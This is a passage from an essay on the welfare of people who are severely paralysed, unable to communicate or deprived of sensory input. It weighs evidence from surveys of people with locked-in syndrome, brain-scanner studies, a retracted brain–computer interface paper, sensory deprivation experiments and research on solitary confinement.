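Shepherd's more convincing examples involve control over one's own mind. People with akinetic mutism, a severe loss of motivation, may lie unresponsive for hours because they form no intention to do anything. They may feel no distress, but it is hard to believe their lives are going well. David Wasserman, a philosopher who commented on the chapter, suggested a harder case, a person whose psychosis fills their head with friendly, supportive voices. Shepherd replies that only a crude hedonist would consider this as good as an ordinary life, since the voices would crowd out many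 richer experiences. A committed hedonist could accept that point and still say the person would be well off if the voices were pleasant enough.

### What kind of harm?

People disagree partly because they mean different things when they call a disability bad. Campbell and Stramondo, in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being* (2017), examine four readings of the claim that disability is typically bad for disabled people and reject all four. They think that most disabilities are neutral in one sense, but that no simple generalisation holds for the other senses. Their later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, written with Wasserman, sets out the main distinctions.

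A condition is intrinsically bad if it lowers well-being directly, whatever else is true of the person's life. Chronic pain is the most plausible example. Claire's paralysis probably isn't intrinsically bad, since lying still doesn't harm her while she is asleep or absorbed in a play. Campbell and Stramondo argue that most disabilities are intrinsically neutral, and few philosophers would disagree.

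A condition is instrumentally bad if its effects do more harm than good. Claire's paralysis stopped her from hiking and teaching, and it made her miserable for the first year or two. It may also have brought her closer to her sister. Whether it has been instrumentally bad depends on the sum of all such effects over her life.

A condition is comparatively bad if the person is worse off overall than they would have been without it. People usually want to know whether a condition is bad in this sense, but this is the hardest kind of badness to establish because it requires comparing the person's actual life with one they didn't live. The encyclopedia entry treats comparative badness as the most ethically important kind.

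Each claim can be about the world as it is or about a world without ableism, meaning prejudice and unfair treatment of disabled people. Campbell and Stramondo point out that fair societies could differ in ways that affect disabled people's welfare, so there may be no single answer to how someone would fare without ableism, or the answer may be impossible to know. LIS makes the problem worse. A fair society might give Claire round-the-clock helpers and a device that speaks as fast as she thinks, and she would have few of the problems that people associate with LIS. It is unclear whether this would show that LIS is harmless or only that technology can replace much of what it takes away.

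How likely a condition is to cause harm is also different from how severe the harm is. An average for Bruno's respondents would hide the wide gap between the happy and unhappy groups, and that gap matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to risk the condition.

### Would it be acceptable to cause LIS?

Suppose someone had caused Claire's stroke by putting a drug in her coffee. At the trial, the defence lawyer reads out her ACSA rating and argues that, because she has adapted, his client did her no lasting harm. Almost everyone would still think the poisoner had done something terribly wrong.

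Several philosophers, including John Harris, Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, have used this kind of reaction to argue that disability is harmful. If disability were neutral, they say, causing it should be no worse than removing it. But people generally think it is wrong to blind someone and good to restore a blind person's sight. The simplest explanation is that blindness makes people worse off.

Barnes (2014), in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability*, replies that causing disability can be wrong for other reasons. One is that nobody has the right to interfere so drastically in another person's life without consent. *Disability and Well-Being*, an entry in the International Encyclopaedia of Ethics, compares this to magically changing someone's sex, which would be wrong even though neither sex is worse than the other. The poisoner also gambled with Claire's life, because he could not know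 that she would adapt well.

Another reason is that becoming disabled can be very hard even if being disabled is not. Ness and Barclay (2023) analyse the difficulties of this transition in *Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter* and conclude that causing disability can be wrong even if disability is just one way of being different. The difficulties can be great even for someone who eventually adapts almost completely, because adapting can take years.

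Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that these reasons count equally against curing a disability without consent, since that is also interference and a newly sighted adult also has to adjust. Barnes would therefore have to say that curing someone without consent is just as wrong as disabling them. The reasons are also harder to apply to very young children, because parents constantly make decisions for them without consent and they would have little to adjust to. Barnes accepts these implications and thinks people find them shocking because of prejudice against disabled people. *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* and *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* argue that her defence does not succeed, and the latter finds that her explanations fail in a number of cases.

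A reply based on lost options accounts for the asymmetry better. Adrienne Asch and Wasserman argue that people usually have more ways of reaching the goods of life than they need. A blind person can enjoy music instead of paintings and be no worse off, just as many of our illiterate ancestors had lives as good as any today. Each ability is still worth having because it gives people another way to reach those goods. This explains why restoring an ability is good and removing it is bad, even if people with and without it can live equally well.

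Some object to counting options because it is unclear how to count them and having more is not always better. A shop that sells water, two juices and three fizzy drinks offers two, three or six options, depending on how one groups the drinks. But these objections matter less for LIS, which removes a great many options however one counts them.

LIS also removes most of the alternative routes that Asch and Wasserman's argument depends on. Losing one of ten routes to friendship may do no harm, even though losing all ten would make friendship impossible. So McMahan is wrong to infer that each disability must be bad by itself from the fact that someone with every disability at once would clearly be badly off. Claire has very few routes left. If her eyelids became too weak to blink, or if the people who can read her code moved away, she could lose conversation altogether. Even while she is content,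 her welfare is much less secure than it was before the stroke. The welfare of a limited emulation with a single text channel would be insecure in the same way.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who hears that Claire is content might draw any of four conclusions:

1. Her life is worth living.
2. Her life is as good as it was before the stroke.
3. The stroke did her no harm.
4. Nothing about her situation needs to be improved.

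The testimony of people with LIS is good evidence that many of their lives are worth living. This is compatible with all three theories of welfare, since these people often report feeling good, getting some of what they want and having close relationships. An ACSA rating does not measure this directly. Someone's worst period may still have been worth living through, so a person who gives a negative rating may still have a life worth living. People's views on staying alive are more relevant. Few of Bruno's respondents wanted euthanasia, and all 17 of the Polish patients on invasive ventilation said they would choose it again. These answers do not show whether life is worth living for those who do want to die, or for those whom no survey has reached.

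The claim that life with LIS is as good as it was before has much less support. Shepherd notes that only five of Bruno's 65 respondents gave a rating of +5, and concludes that the vast majority thought their lives had got worse. That goes too far, because +5 stands for the best period before LIS, and most healthy people are not living through the best period of their lives either. If Claire would have rated her life at +2 in the week before her stroke, her present +3 is an improvement. The survey has no ratings from before LIS, so it cannot show whether respondents' lives improved in this way.

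Evidence about other disabilities makes full equality unlikely for most people. The ethics encyclopaedia's *Disability and Well-Being* compares Albrecht and Devlieger's 54.3% with the 80–85% of people without disabilities who say they are satisfied or very satisfied. The questions were worded differently, so the exact gap means little. But a 2023 review by Avram Hiller, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that in most studies disabled people also rate their well-being somewhat lower than others do, and much lower for certain disabilities, although most disabled people have good lives.

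Anyone who claims that the stroke did no harm is comparing Claire's life with the one she would otherwise have had. Suppose she was miserable at 41 because her marriage was ending. At 51 she could be happier than she was just before the stroke but less happy than she would have been without it. Even if she is now exactly as happy as she would have been, she still went through the bad years while she adapted. Some disabled people say their disability made their lives better, and they may be right. But people cannot observe the life they did not have, and they may think it would have been better or worse than it really would have been. The dialysis patients seem to have overestimated how cheerful they would have been without kidney disease.

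A content person can still benefit from pain relief, a faster way of communicating or more company, so the testimony does not show that Claire's situation needs no improvement. She may also be entitled to things she has stopped asking for. *Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from those that are a poor guide to what justice requires. Preferences of the second kind can be rational. If Claire says that she doesn't need a powered wheelchair, she may be right that she is happy without one, and her health service may still owe her one. Similarly, the Spanish accountant's happiness does not show that he had enough help to stay with his family instead of moving into a residential home.

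## What can be known about people who are conscious but cannot answer?

Everyone who has rated their own life with LIS could still blink, spell or type an answer. People in the complete locked-in state cannot do any of these, and neither can people with cognitive motor dissociation (CMD), whose responses to commands appear only in brain recordings.

The two conditions raise different doubts. Someone who reaches the complete locked-in state through ALS was communicating until their eye muscles failed, so the doubt is whether they are still conscious and thinking clearly. Someone with CMD has shown that they can understand and follow an instruction, but the injury may also have damaged their memory, mood or reasoning, and nobody knows how much.

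### Playing tennis in a scanner

In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a severe head injury. People in this state wake and sleep but show no sign of awareness. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* (2024) describes how the researchers put her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each task produced a distinct pattern of brain activity, similar to that in healthy volunteers.

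Graham adds that she kept each image going for 30 seconds, stopped when the researchers told her to relax, and did this several times. Hearing the word "tennis" might trigger a brief automatic response in the brain, but such a response is unlikely to last half a minute and then stop on request.

Patients can use the same method to answer questions by imagining one activity for "yes" and another for "no". A man whom doctors had presumed vegetative for 12 years correctly answered 12 different questions this way over several sessions. He knew his name, where he was, and the name of his care worker, whom he had met after his injury, so he was still forming new memories. He told the researchers that he was not in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television.

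Nobody could check the patient's answer about pain, but his correct answers to the other questions make it credible. The answer is also a report of experienced well-being from someone who had seemed unable to report anything. But it covers only the times when the researchers asked, and he could not tell them about anything they did not ask about.

### How common CMD is

Graham put the share of vegetative patients with covert awareness at roughly 15%. The best current figures come from *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), which pooled data from six centres in several countries. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) did follow them according to fMRI or EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

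The rise from 15% to 25% is partly due to a change in which patients were counted. Of the 241 patients, 101 were already showing some signs of consciousness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes, and 32 of these (32%) passed a brain test. Among the 140 who appeared to be in a coma or a vegetative state, 28 passed, or 20%, which is the fairer figure to compare with Graham's.

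A patient who fails the tests may still be conscious. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, and only 43 of them (38%) passed. The scanner tasks require a person to remember an instruction and concentrate for minutes, which is harder than squeezing a hand once. If the tests missed people equally often in both groups and never gave a false positive, about 65% of the 241 unresponsive patients would be able to follow commands. Neither assumption is safe, so 65% is not a usable estimate, but the tests could have missed many patients.

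The 25% could also be too high for patients in general. The centres did not draw a random sample, and most patients had survived long enough after their injury to reach a specialist hospital. The rate varied from 2% at one site to 45% at another. Patients who had both fMRI and EEG were also more likely to pass at least one test (46%) than those who had only fMRI (18%) or only EEG (13%). The two methods hardly agreed on which patients could follow commands. Awareness fluctuates after a brain injury, which could explain some of the disagreement, but some of the positive results may also be false.

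### A claim of contentment that did not survive

People in the complete locked-in state have been harder to reach than people with CMD. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, note that complete paralysis of the eyes makes it impossible even to detect consciousness. A brain–computer interface (BCI), which turns brain activity into commands for a computer, should in principle get around the paralysis. But for years the BCIs that worked for people with some eye movement failed for people with none. Some researchers suspected that a person who can no longer act gradually stops forming intentions. If so, the complete locked-in state could damage the mind as well as hide it, and the same worry would apply to any human-like mind that could not act.

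In 2017, a team in Tübingen described four people with ALS who were completely locked in or entering that state (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*). The patients heard statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France" and thought "yes" or "no" while sensors on the scalp measured blood oxygen in the brain. The team reported that a computer could tell the answers apart more than 70% of the time. They also reported that three of the patients repeatedly answered "yes" to questions about their quality of life, which they took as a sign of a positive attitude to life.

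The paper seemed to offer direct testimony of contentment from people with no ordinary way to communicate, which the LIS surveys could not provide. The team warned readers to be cautious about these answers. But the senior researcher, Niels Birbaumer, also hoped that more patients would "decide for life" when they needed a ventilator, according to the blog of PLOS, the paper's publisher.

In *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, Spüler (2019) reanalysed the published data and found that the computer distinguished "yes" from "no" only 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. He also found that the team had wrongly averaged away the variation between sessions and then treated 20 neighbouring sensors as independent measurements, although they picked up much the same signal. Spüler shuffled the "yes" and "no" labels at random ten times, which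 should have removed any real difference, but the team's method still found a significant difference every time.

The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main research funder, also investigated, and its *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) reported misconduct by Birbaumer and Chaudhary. They had not filmed all the sessions, although the paper said they had, and they had left out a lot of data without making this clear. In October 2019 the journal's editors warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2019) that the data and conclusions might be unreliable, and that December the journal retracted the paper (*Retraction*, 2019).

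Birbaumer told reporters he stood by his studies, according to Scientific American. He sued the DFG, and they settled in 2022. The DFG said its sanctions remained largely intact, although the settlement ended them on 1 January 2023. Both sides agreed that the DFG had followed its procedures properly, but the court made no final finding about the alleged misconduct.

After the retraction, the three patients' "yes" answers no longer count as evidence that people in the complete locked-in state are content. The retraction is not evidence that they are miserable either, since answers that a computer cannot distinguish from chance don't show how anyone feels. The DFG did not rule on whether communication in this state is possible.

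A different technique had already given some reason to think that communication is possible in the complete locked-in state. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* (2018) describes three people with late-stage ALS who controlled a brain-computer interface using flickering green and blue lights. One of them entered the complete locked-in state during the 27-month study, kept operating the system accurately and used it to answer yes-no questions. Spüler, who concluded that there was no sound evidence of communication in this state, did not discuss this case.

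### One man's messages

In 2022 Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues reported in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* that a man with ALS had spelled out whole sentences. He was born in 1985 and had been on a ventilator since 2016. He communicated with an eye-tracker for a year, until he could no longer hold his gaze steady, and then his family read his eye movements using a spelling system of their own. When he realised that he would lose those movements as well, he asked for another way to communicate. While he could still answer with his eyes, he used them to consent to brain surgery.

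In March 2019 surgeons placed two small grids of electrodes in the parts of his brain that control movement. For almost three months the researchers asked him to try to move his hand, tongue or feet, or to imagine doing so, but his brain cells did not respond consistently enough to give a usable signal. They then played him a tone whose pitch rose and fell with the firing of a few of the cells, and he learned to control it. He held the tone high for "yes" and low for "no". A synthetic voice read out groups of letters, then single letters, and he accepted or rejected each one. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (2024), a later analysis of the case, explains that he had to make each choice twice, once to select and once to confirm.

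He spelled 1.08 characters a minute on average, so a 40-character request took about 37 minutes. He tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them. Three of the paper's authors judged what was intelligible, and they accepted misspelled or unfinished words if the family or an experimenter agreed on the meaning, which allowed for generous readings. But a random process that often produces "yes" would almost never produce a request for goulash soup, so the evidence that he was communicating is much stronger than anything in the retracted paper.

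Many of his messages were about his care. He wanted his head higher when visitors came, socks but no shirt at night, and gel on his eyes much more often. He asked for an album by the band Tool, played loud, and for beer, which he received through a feeding tube. He told his four-year-old son that he loved him and asked whether he would like to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*. On the last day in the dataset, he said his biggest wish was to have a new bed and to come along to a barbecue the next day.

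These messages show that he had preferences, close relationships and plans, which is evidence against the idea that people in this state necessarily stop forming intentions. They do not show how happy he was, because the published messages contain no judgment of his life as a whole, and someone can love his son and want a beer while finding most of the day very hard.

It is also unclear how typical he is of people in the complete locked-in state. The researchers acknowledge that by averaging over many trials they could still detect slight differences between his eye movements for "yes" and "no", so he may not have been completely locked in by the strictest definition. His brain scan before surgery showed no shrinkage, unlike the scans of the two end-stage patients who Gobert and colleagues suspected had lost consciousness. Grosse-Wentrup argues in *The Elusive Goal of BCI-based Communication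 with CLIS-ALS Patients* that advancing ALS brings broad changes in the brain and in thinking, which may be why BCIs have so often failed. Some people in the complete locked-in state may therefore be as lively as this man, while others are barely conscious or unconscious.

BCIs now work far better for people who have more movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with ALS who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He communicated at 56 words a minute, stayed in touch with friends and kept a full-time job. But he could still try to speak, indistinctly, and the implant decoded those attempts. Nobody knows whether it would keep working if he lost his remaining movement. The patient who kept using the flickering lights gives some hope that people who learn to use a BCI earlier could continue after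 becoming completely locked in, which might be easier than learning to use one then.

### Graham's argument about the burden of proof

Most people with CMD cannot send messages like these, so anyone judging their welfare has to rely on indirect evidence. Graham starts from outsiders' poor record of judging life with a disability. He cites surveys in which 82% of healthcare professionals and 64% of the public would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state. These surveys are weak evidence of what people think about CMD, because many respondents may have assumed they would feel nothing and seen no point in continuing, rather than expecting to suffer.

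Graham also argues that people with CMD keep many of the capacities that make a good life possible. The imagery task alone requires attention, understanding of language and working memory. In another experiment, a man who had been unresponsive for 16 years watched a suspenseful film in a scanner, and his brain activity rose and fell much as healthy viewers' did, which suggests he was following the plot and perhaps feeling the suspense. When researchers read jokes to two patients diagnosed as vegetative, facial sensors detected the beginnings of a smile in one of them.

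With these capacities, a patient could have at least some of what counts as good under each theory of welfare. A hedonist can point to the pleasure of music, massage or a warm breeze. A desire theorist can note that people with other severe conditions often come to want different things, so a patient may no longer care about old ambitions. An objective-list theorist can count knowledge, the appreciation of beauty and being loved. Graham suggests that staying hopeful in such circumstances is also an achievement.

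This evidence is limited because it comes from different patients, often studied one at a time. The man who followed the film and the man who answered questions about hockey show what is possible with CMD, but they may not be typical of the 60 patients whom Bodien and colleagues identified. Many of those patients may be able to follow a command but not a plot. The same capacities also make more kinds of suffering possible. A patient who understands speech can hear visitors talking as though the patient were not there, and one who remembers painful physiotherapy can dread the next session. Graham accepts this and acknowledges that many patients get little stimulation and may be in pain from lying still.

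Finally, Graham argues that the burden of proof falls on people who think that a patient would be better off dead, because death normally harms the person who dies. He thinks that they have not met this burden, which is a weaker claim than saying that these lives are worth living.

But keeping someone alive can also harm them if they are suffering and cannot ask for it to stop. An opponent could therefore demand proof that continued treatment does no harm, which nobody could supply either. One possible reply is that death is permanent, whereas carers can try to relieve suffering and researchers may find a way to communicate. That favours waiting, especially in the first weeks after an injury, when doctors and families often decide to withdraw treatment before anyone can make a reliable prognosis. It is a weaker reason to keep treating a patient whose condition has not changed in 20 years,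 or one who had clearly said beforehand that they would not want this.

### Whether the testimony transfers

Graham points to people with LIS to show that someone can live well with hardly any movement. He argues that CMD restricts a person's agency in much the same way, so it would be arbitrary to say that people with LIS have lives worth living and people with CMD do not. But unlike people with CMD, people with LIS can communicate, and some bioethicists think this is what makes their lives worth living.

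Communication appears to matter to the welfare of people with LIS. Graham (2018), in *Domains of Well-Being in Minimally Conscious Patients*, cites a study in which the ability to communicate and to take part in family and community life were significant determinants of their quality of life. In Bruno's survey, people who had recovered some speech were more likely to be happy. Rousseau's respondents who relied on a yes-no code gave somewhat lower ratings, though that difference may have been due to chance.

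All of these comparisons are between people who communicate well and people who communicate badly. Surveys cannot include anyone who cannot communicate at all, so applying their results to such people is extrapolation. Losing the last means of communication may also be worse than any earlier loss. A person with a slow, tiring code can still say that their leg hurts. The man with the implant needed his eyes moistened much more often than his carers had realised, and without the implant he could not have told them. Someone without one might adapt to paralysis and still have dry, sore eyes every day.

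Graham replies that people can have good relationships without communicating. Drawing on the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, he argues that being cared for connects a person to others even if they cannot respond, and that a patient who understands speech and other people's feelings can appreciate this care. He also cites research in which perceived social support was the strongest predictor of a good quality of life with locked-in syndrome.

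This is plausible for a patient whose family knows they are conscious and talks to them, but much less plausible for a patient everybody believes is unconscious. Perceived support also depends partly on communication, because people usually find out whether others care about them by asking for things and seeing what happens. So the testimony of people with LIS is evidence, for these patients too, that paralysis alone need not make a life bad, but it gives little guidance on how bad it is to be unable to answer.

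### Looking at moments instead of whole lives

Relatives who have to decide about treatment often say that the patient "would not want to live like this". Graham and Naci (2021), in *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury*, point out that this is a guess at the patient's evaluated well-being. The guess can be wrong because the patient's standards may have changed since the injury, and it can leave out how the patient's days feel. Graham and Naci think it reasonable to say that a patient whose moments are mostly pleasant has an acceptable quality of life, even if the patient's overall satisfaction with life is low.

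An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues illustrates the difference between how an experience feels and how people later judge it. Volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The second trial contained more pain, but most people chose to repeat it, apparently because it ended less badly. People can therefore prefer, in retrospect, an experience that felt worse overall.

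There are also practical reasons to give experienced well-being more weight in patients who cannot communicate. A grimace or a relaxed face may reveal pain or comfort, but not what a person thinks of their life as a whole. Some researchers also hope to measure pleasure and pain from brain activity. If a patient can answer a few questions in a scanner, "Are you in pain?" is easier to answer than "Is your life going well?"

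Graham and Naci do not want families to ignore evaluated well-being, and they acknowledge that moments are hard to add together. Nobody knows how many hours of enjoyable music would make up for ten minutes of severe pain. The approach also suits hedonists better than desire theorists, who would object that a patient may have good reasons for disliking a life that feels fairly pleasant. It is least useful in the complete locked-in state, where patients have no facial expressions to read and any measure based on brain activity would first have to be checked against reports from people who can communicate.

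Giving more weight to experience also makes the LIS surveys less relevant. Graham and Naci say that people with LIS seem more concerned with everyday frustrations and pleasures than with the story of their lives, but they admit that the reports they rely on are themselves evaluations. We cannot infer from a rating of +3 on the ACSA how someone feels on an ordinary afternoon. Nobody appears to have sampled the moods of people with LIS through the day, as Riis and colleagues did with dialysis patients. Such a study would be possible, since participants could answer each prompt with one blink, and it would provide better evidence about people who cannot answer than another survey of life satisfaction.

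## Does the evidence extend to losing the senses as well as movement?

LIS takes away movement but leaves most sensation, so the ratings in the LIS surveys are weak evidence about a mind with hardly any sensory input. Better evidence about reduced sensory input comes from deafblind people, volunteers in sensory deprivation experiments and flotation tanks, and, less directly, prisoners in solitary confinement.

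### Deafblindness

People are deafblind if their combined loss of sight and hearing interferes with communicating and getting information. *Psychological and social consequences of deafblindness for siblings* notes that most deafblind people keep some sight or hearing. It cites an estimate that about 0.2% of the world's population is severely deafblind and about 2% has a milder form.

Research on the well-being of people with both sight and hearing loss is thin. Heine and Browning's (2014) review, *Mental health and dual sensory loss in older adults*, included only eight studies, of which seven dealt with depression, one with quality of life and none with anxiety. Overall, older people with both losses had worse mental health, with depressive symptoms or a risk of developing them. Some of this may come from other illnesses or bereavement, which are common in old age. A link with depression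 also doesn't show how many of these people would call their lives good.

Even less is known about people who are deafblind from birth. *Participation experiences of people with deafblindness or dual sensory loss*, a review of how deafblind people take part in everyday life, found very few studies of this group. In one, by Dalby and colleagues, people deafblind from birth had more difficulty with communication, mobility, daily activities and social contact than people who became deafblind later. The second group struggled more with adjusting to their sensory loss and to losing their former roles and independence.

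This is consistent with Bogart's finding that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied than those who acquired one, because people can have more difficulties without being less satisfied. The comparison between congenital and acquired deafblindness is also confounded. *Unseen Care, Unequal Worlds* points out that people who are deafblind from birth often have intellectual or neurological disabilities as well, while those who become deafblind later may not.

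Touch can replace much of what deafblind people miss. Some rest their hands on a signer's hands to follow the signs, some have words spelled into their palm, and some read braille. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and could communicate only with some home-made signs until a teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand when she was six. Keller later earned a degree and wrote several books. Like the Spanish accountant with LIS, she had one good channel of communication and a devoted helper. But she could also walk and pick things up, which a paralysed deafblind person could not.

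### The McGill experiments

In 1951 the psychologist Donald Hebb of McGill University received a grant from Canada's Defence Research Board to study monotony. According to Scientific American's *The Modern Condition*, the practical worry was that soldiers and factory workers increasingly had little to do but watch instruments. Hebb's colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954.

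The volunteers were students, and Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported that they earned $20 a day for lying on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. Translucent goggles let them see a foggy glow but no shapes. Thick gloves and cardboard gauntlets dulled their sense of touch. According to Macmillan's *Sensory Deprivation*, a U-shaped pillow and the hum of a fan and air conditioner masked other sounds, and the volunteers stayed in bed around the clock except for meals and visits to the toilet.

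Many participants could not tolerate sensory deprivation for long. According to *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron*, the longest anyone lasted was six days. Participants reported intense visual imagery, including hallucinations, and lost track of where they were and what time it was. They had trouble concentrating and did worse on mental tests afterwards. Hebb concluded in 1958 that changing what a person perceives could badly deform the personality, even without pain or drugs.

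The psychiatrist Donald Ewen Cameron, working elsewhere in Montreal, adapted Hebb's methods and kept some of his patients in sensory deprivation for much longer, up to 35 days. But he used more force than Hebb, as well as drugs and hypnosis, so nobody can tell how much of what happened to his patients was due to the lack of stimulation.

### How much did the volunteers expect to suffer?

The McGill students knew they were in an unusual experiment, and people often behave and feel as they think an experiment requires. Psychologists call the cues that create these expectations demand characteristics. Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested whether these cues could produce the symptoms of sensory deprivation without any deprivation.

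Twenty male students each spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with a desk, two comfortable chairs, a sandwich and iced water. They could walk about, hear birds and cars outside, and add up columns of numbers. Ten of them first met an experimenter in a white coat, who took a medical history within sight of a tray of drugs labelled "Emergency Tray". These students signed an alarming release form, were told that hallucinations and disorientation were not unusual, and had a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". The other ten met the experimenter in ordinary clothes and were told they were only a control group.

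The ten students who had been led to expect trouble reported far more of it than the controls. Some saw the walls waver or the objects on the desk move, and one pressed the button, partly because of what he called "disorganization of senses". Orne and Scheibe wrote that these students gave the impression of "almost being tortured", while most of the controls seemed relaxed. These ten also did worse than the controls on 13 of 14 test measures, but only six of the differences were significant, even by a lenient standard.

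This is good evidence that expectation can make a harmless room unpleasant. It does not show that expectation caused everything that happened at McGill, where the students stayed for days and actually lost most patterned sight, sound and touch. Most of the experiences in the lit room were mild and did not particularly upset the students. Orne and Scheibe say that their data provide no evidence about the effects of actual deprivation. Suggestion may also have helped keep the controls calm, since they had good reason to think that nothing would happen.

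Participants' expectations remain a problem in more recent work. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* reports an experiment in which participants spent one session in sensory deprivation and another alone in an office for comparison. Those who began with the office session reported more psychosis-like experiences throughout the experiment, possibly because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

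Medical cases give some reason to think that a lack of input can disturb perception without these cues. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955), a thesis from the McGill laboratory, reviews reports going back to 1863 of patients who became delirious after cataract surgery. In the earliest report, at least seven patients, all over 60, became delirious between the second and fourth nights after the surgeon bandaged their eyes, and all recovered. The operation could have caused the delirium, but in 1879 a doctor also saw it in a patient he had only placed in a dark room before surgery. These patients had not volunteered for an experiment on hallucinations, but they were old, ill and probably frightened.

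Amputees provide a more lasting example. Doane cites a compilation of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93% of patients still felt the missing limb. Estimates of how many had pain in it varied widely, with one as high as 75%. Doane explained all these cases by proposing that normal perception depends on a continual supply of varied input, and that the brain may produce sensations of its own when the supply stops. If he was right, a person who lost all sensation might still feel things, perhaps even pain, rather than peaceful emptiness.

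Doane also cites a study of 24 children with amputations in which none who lost a limb before age six developed a phantom limb. The study was small and Doane calls it far from conclusive, but it suggests that losing input may be more disturbing to a brain that has learned to use it than to one that never had it. That would be bad for an emulation copied from an adult.

### Why people pay to float

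Some people now choose sensory deprivation to relax. *On 'modified human agents'* describes the neuroscientist John Lilly visiting Hebb's laboratory in the early 1950s. Lilly later immersed volunteers in water at body temperature. In a modern flotation session, a person lies on their back in a quiet pool with so much Epsom salt in it that they float without effort. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2018) explain in *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* that the aim is to minimise sight, sound, smell, taste, touch, temperature and the sense of balance and bodily position, along with most movement and speech.

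By that description, floaters lose at least as much input as the McGill students did, but they tend to feel better. Feinstein's team gave a one-hour session to 50 people with anxiety disorders, 46 of whom were also depressed, without a comparison group. According to *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, earlier research on such patients shows that single sessions are well tolerated and that anxiety and depression are lower for more than 48 hours afterwards.

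Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016), in *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, randomly assigned 50 people with generalised anxiety to twelve sessions or a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly in those who floated, and the improvement was still present six months later, according to *The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy*. However, participants knew which group they were in, and those who floated had more reason to expect to feel better than those on the waiting list. That expectation may have contributed to their improvement, just as expectation harmed the students with the emergency button.

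The feasibility trial used a better comparison, an hour in a reclining "zero gravity" chair. It randomised 75 anxious and depressed people and mainly tested whether they would keep attending. People assigned to weekly one-hour floats completed 85% of their six sessions, and those who could choose how long and how often to float completed 89%. So anxious people could generally tolerate floating. But the researchers had initially screened 1,715 people to arrive at these 75, and anyone who dreaded the idea had probably dropped out or never applied.

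Six one-hour floats spread over weeks total six hours, whereas a student who stayed in the McGill experiment for six days had about 144 hours of low sensory input, almost without a break. Floaters can also get out whenever they like and know the session will end soon. Flotation is good evidence that low sensory input is not unpleasant in itself, but it cannot show how a person would feel after a week of it.

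### Solitary confinement

Solitary confinement lasts much longer, but it takes away company far more than sensation. Prisoners can still see, hear, feel and move around a small cell. Many researchers have described serious harm. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian interviewed 14 prisoners who were suing over their conditions and found disturbances of perception, mood, thinking and impulse control. In 2003 Craig Haney found higher rates of anxiety, lethargy and irrational anger among 100 prisoners in a high-security isolation unit than in national samples. Neither study shows whether isolation caused these problems, since prisons tend to isolate people who are already disturbed. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed on whether mentally ill prisoners are more likely to be isolated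 and on whether isolation harms them.

O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues (2010) tried to separate the two in Colorado. In *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation*, they followed men held alone in their cells for about 23 hours a day. They compared them with men who had returned to ordinary prison, most of whom had also faced a segregation hearing, and with a group in a psychiatric prison. Of the 302 men they approached, 270 took part and filled in psychological tests about every three months for a year.

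All the groups improved slightly at first and then stayed much the same, although the researchers had expected the isolated men to deteriorate, and to do so faster if they were mentally ill. About 20% of participants improved over the year and 7% got worse. The isolated men had many more symptoms than the general public, but they already had them at the first test, and so did most of the comparison groups.

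Critics attacked the study, and Solitary Watch's *Controversial Colorado Study Shows Prisoners “Improve” in Solitary Confinement* quotes one who called its approach "fatally flawed". It also quotes Jamie Fellner of Human Rights Watch, a member of the study's advisory board, who was surprised by the findings but considered the research serious.

The more important objections concern the timing of the first test and mixing between the groups. The National Institute of Corrections' *The Effects of Solitary Confinement*, a commentary on the study, raises the possibility that isolation had already harmed the men before the study began. They had spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test, so the study would have missed any harm in the first few weeks. Some isolated men also returned to ordinary prison during the year, and some men in the comparison groups spent time in segregation,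 which would tend to hide a difference between the groups.

In *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (National Institute of Justice, 2017), one of the researchers accepts several of these limitations and advises against applying the results to prisons with harsher conditions. The researcher rejects the complaint that prisoners would hide their symptoms on a questionnaire, since they reported many, and cites a meta-analysis in which isolation had small to moderate harmful effects, no larger than those of imprisonment in general. The Colorado result is therefore less unusual than it first seemed, although a minority of prisoners could still be severely harmed even if the average effect is modest.

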